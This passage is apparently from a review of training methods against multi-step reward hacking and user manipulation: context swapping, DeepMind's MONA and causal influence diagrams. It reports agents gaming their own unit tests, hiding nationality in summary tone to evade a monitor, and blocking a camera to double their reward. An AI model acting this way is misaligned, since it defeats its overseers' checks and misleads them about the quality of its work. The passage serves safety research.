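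We can calculate the size of this effect by again assuming a large population with values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the learners find a cooperative state and defect, which earns the top reward of 1/2, so they fill the whole top fifth. Their average $p$ is 1/3. The bottom fifth consists of learners that cooperated after someone else's defection, and their average $p$ is 2/3. One round of copying therefore lowers the population's average by 1/15, whereas without swapping it raised the average by about 1/60. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it shows that with swapping the outer loop pushes in the same direction as the inner loop.

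In the experiments, swapping brought behaviour close to that seen under ordinary training in both unit tests. It also worked when the outer loop was REINFORCE, and for Q-learning with no outer loop. With swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated more than half the time, because an agent's current habit was no longer correlated with the state the agent found itself in.

The exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but the fixed order of rotation may be part of the reason. Each learner always follows the same neighbour, and copying can make neighbours identical. Suppose four neighbours in a row always cooperate and the other six learners always defect. Three of the cooperators follow a cooperator and earn 0, while the fourth follows a defector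 and earns −1. One defector follows a cooperator and earns 1/2, and the other five earn −1/2. The outer loop then replaces the bottom two learners, a cooperator and a defector, with copies of the top two, a defector and a cooperator, so the number of cooperators stays at four. In a large population, a copy seldom lands next to its original. Shuffling the order after every step would test this explanation.

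### Why swapping failed for the news recommender

Context swapping had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far readers changed when population-based training selected the recommenders. It mainly made recommenders learn less well when there was no outer loop. The experiment used 20 learners and an interval of 10, so the condition on $N$ and $T$ held.

Krueger and colleagues believe that the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge. Each copy starts with the same readers, but the best article for a given type of reader may later differ between copies, so a learner that moves between copies keeps encountering readers whose preferences it hasn't learned.

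There are two other possible reasons, which the paper doesn't test. One is that changes in readers last. A learner returns to its first copy of the environment after 20 steps, having survived two rounds of copying, but the condition on $N$ and $T$ covers only one interval. The other is that much of the change may not have come from an incentive. Moving a recommender to another copy of the environment doesn't stop it from changing readers by accident.

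The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence each other. Real users talk to each other and use several services, so a learner's effect on one group could reach the group it serves next. In the game, if a share $\ell$ of the benefit of cooperating leaked into the copy that the learner enters next, cooperating would still lower the learner's immediate reward by 1/2 but would add $\ell$ to its next reward. Cooperating would therefore raise its total reward once $\ell$ exceeded 1/2. For a behaviour that doesn't lower reward at first, even a small leak could be enough to create an incentive.

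Copied learners could also undo the separation. Swapping removes the advantage one learner has over others in its pool, but a pool of cooperators still earns more on average than a pool of defectors (0 versus −1/2). A developer who ran several pools and kept the best one would again be selecting for cooperation. And if a company serves all its users with copies of one model, moving users between copies leaves them with the same learner. Both points are inferences, since Krueger and colleagues tested neither case.

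Swapping in an A/B test like Cursor's would mean randomly reassigning users between the versions every day. A version that made its users easier to serve would then improve the other version's results about as much as its own. But the test would also miss real benefits that take weeks to appear, such as users learning to give the model better instructions.

### MONA: approval in place of later reward

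MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the credit for later reward from the update itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed it to counter multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent may first weaken the test of its work and then do work that passes only the weakened test.

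Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action at step $t$ by its own reward and everything that follows. MONA cuts off what follows and adds an approval reward:

$$r_t+\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{j-t}r_j\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad r^I_t+r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but its estimate must not depend on what happened after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps if the approval accounts for the value of that preparation. With a policy gradient, the program splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy as usual.

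In the first of three test environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting this gap in the grading. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. This agent earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Both agents were trained with the same reward scheme, and the only difference was whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests.

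The second environment was a made-up loan office. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher, and the monitor rarely penalised them. They had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base their decisions on the tone. When the researchers switched the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

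The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both in and score twice. In the researchers' released data, as summarised in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the agent under ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

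These agents might have avoided the trick only because they never came across it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the blocking. They also tried longer horizons, where the return covered several steps before approval took over, and these led to more blocking. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the trick appeared only at longer horizons. But in practice, a developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes.

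MONA does not prevent single-step tricks. The programming agent can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and any agent can gain reward by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also does not guarantee that longer tricks never occur. An action that earns a high immediate reward may happen to set one up, and the agent then needs to look only one step ahead to finish it.

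### When the approval depends on outcomes

The rule against using real outcomes is hard to follow because outcomes are the easiest way to find out whether an action was useful. Farquhar and colleagues tested a compromise in the loan office. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself, but it learned to influence the frozen copy instead, again through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

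They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, the overseer approves only of steps that would help the overseer finish the task. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole episode, observes the final reward and returns it as approval, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath began to explore the region between them by having a program learn approval from examples. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the camera trick, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best version showed no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this low success rate to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original ones took about a million. An agent that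 mostly fails at the task has had little chance to discover the trick, so the absence of reward hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### From steps in an episode to updates

MONA prevents an action from getting credit for rewards at later steps of the episode. It doesn't change how an outer loop scores its learners, so the outer loop can still give credit for effects that carry across updates. In Krueger and colleagues' game, population-based training spread cooperation even though the inner learners were already myopic.

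To extend MONA across updates, a developer would have to apply its rule to every score used to change, copy or select a learner. In a method like LaMer, an attempt's score would be its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be for later attempts, and the actual results of those later attempts wouldn't count toward it. In population-based training, the developer could score learners on environments that none of them had influenced, or have an overseer judge a record of their actions.

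The overseer would then have to judge how an action is likely to affect a later update, which seems much harder than judging whether a unit test is correct. The source of approval would also need protection. If the developer regularly retrained an approval model on what happened after the actions it approved, real outcomes would influence later approval, and a policy could gain by shaping the model's training data. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested MONA in this setting.

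### Taking the path out of a causal diagram

A designer can also keep the horizon the same and change what the reward depends on. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposed drawing the training set-up as a graph, because different training methods give different graphs, some of which contain problematic incentives. The graph has nodes for the agent's decision, the reward and other relevant facts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

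We can then check for an unwanted incentive by following the graph's arrows. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on some fact if influencing that fact is a means to more reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that fact, to the reward.

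Their worked example is a service that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. It has two relevant paths:

$$\text{posts}\to\text{clicks}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{posts}\to\text{user's opinions}\to\text{clicks}$$

The first is what the designers want, since people click on posts that interest them. The second gives the service a reason to change opinions, for instance because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The redesign replaces real clicks with the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences:

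$$\text{posts}\to\text{predicted clicks}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{posts}\to\text{user's opinions}$$

Posts still affect opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. The service therefore loses its incentive to manipulate users but keeps its incentive to show them suitable posts. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would receive if the service offered only that post, so that earlier posts don't affect the prediction.

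MONA passes the same test. Farquhar and colleagues graphed an action at one step and showed that paths run from it to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no path runs through a later state to a reward that counts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state in the episode.

A graph includes only the paths its designer draws, and retraining can add a path that was not in the original. If the service collects new clicks each month and retrains its prediction model on them, posts change opinions, opinions change clicks, clicks change the model, and the model sets next month's reward. A learner trained only on this month's reward is not rewarded for effects along that path, but an outer loop that selected among services by next month's reward would reward them.

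The graphs also can't express how strong an incentive is, and the designer must know what affects what to draw them. They describe the incentives of an optimal policy, but a real learner can make mistakes. In the game against one's own last move, the present move can't affect the present state, so a one-step graph contains no incentive to control that state. Some myopic Q-learning agents cooperated anyway because they mistook a correlation for an effect. Swapping stopped them from cooperating, but a designer who relied on the graph would have seen no need to swap.

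### What happens to useful exploration

The credit that rewards an agent for making its future data easier also rewards it for finding things out. On the three-arm slot machine, a learner that counts only the first pull plays safe, but MONA can restore the test pull through approval. Let $A_{\text{test}}$ and $A_{\text{safe}}$ be the overseer's estimates of the later reward after each choice. The agent tests if

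$$0.5+A_{\text{test}}>0.6+A_{\text{safe}}$$

The correct estimates are 1 and 0.6, a difference of 0.4. The agent explores if the difference is above 0.1, so it would still explore even if the overseer missed more than half the value of the information. Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version. If approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way, the myopic agent acts optimally. If approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

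But an overseer who sees no use in the test pull will give both choices the same approval, and the agent will make the safe choice. The loss is greatest for exploration whose value nobody foresees. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is a good one because the rules define winning perfectly, but when the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a real discovery or may only exploit the flaw, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. In January 2025 the team judged that this loss wasn't justified for the systems of the time, and recommended more monitoring first.

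It may be possible to remove the incentive for unwanted influence while keeping more of the exploration if the two raise later reward in different ways. LaMer resets the puzzle before every attempt and keeps only the model's notes, so an early attempt can earn credit for what the model found out but not for any change to the puzzle. Context swapping separates the two in a similar way as long as the copies of the environment stay alike. An agent that had found the exit of one maze could use that knowledge in an identical maze, but a door it had propped open would help only the next agent in the first maze. This separation fails with real users, because what an agent learns about one person is useful mainly with that person. Swapping would then remove the reward for getting to know users along with the reward for changing them.

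Both kinds of influence change parameters by the same route, from actions to data to the update, so E-MAML's data term would reinforce both alike. A developer can make this credit safer by measuring the updated learner on tasks that its earlier actions couldn't have affected, much as the teacher in SOAR was rewarded based on real maths problems that it never saw. A service with regular users has no such tasks, because the people who would judge the new version have already interacted with the old one. New users could judge it instead, but the model would then get no credit for what it had learned about its regular users.
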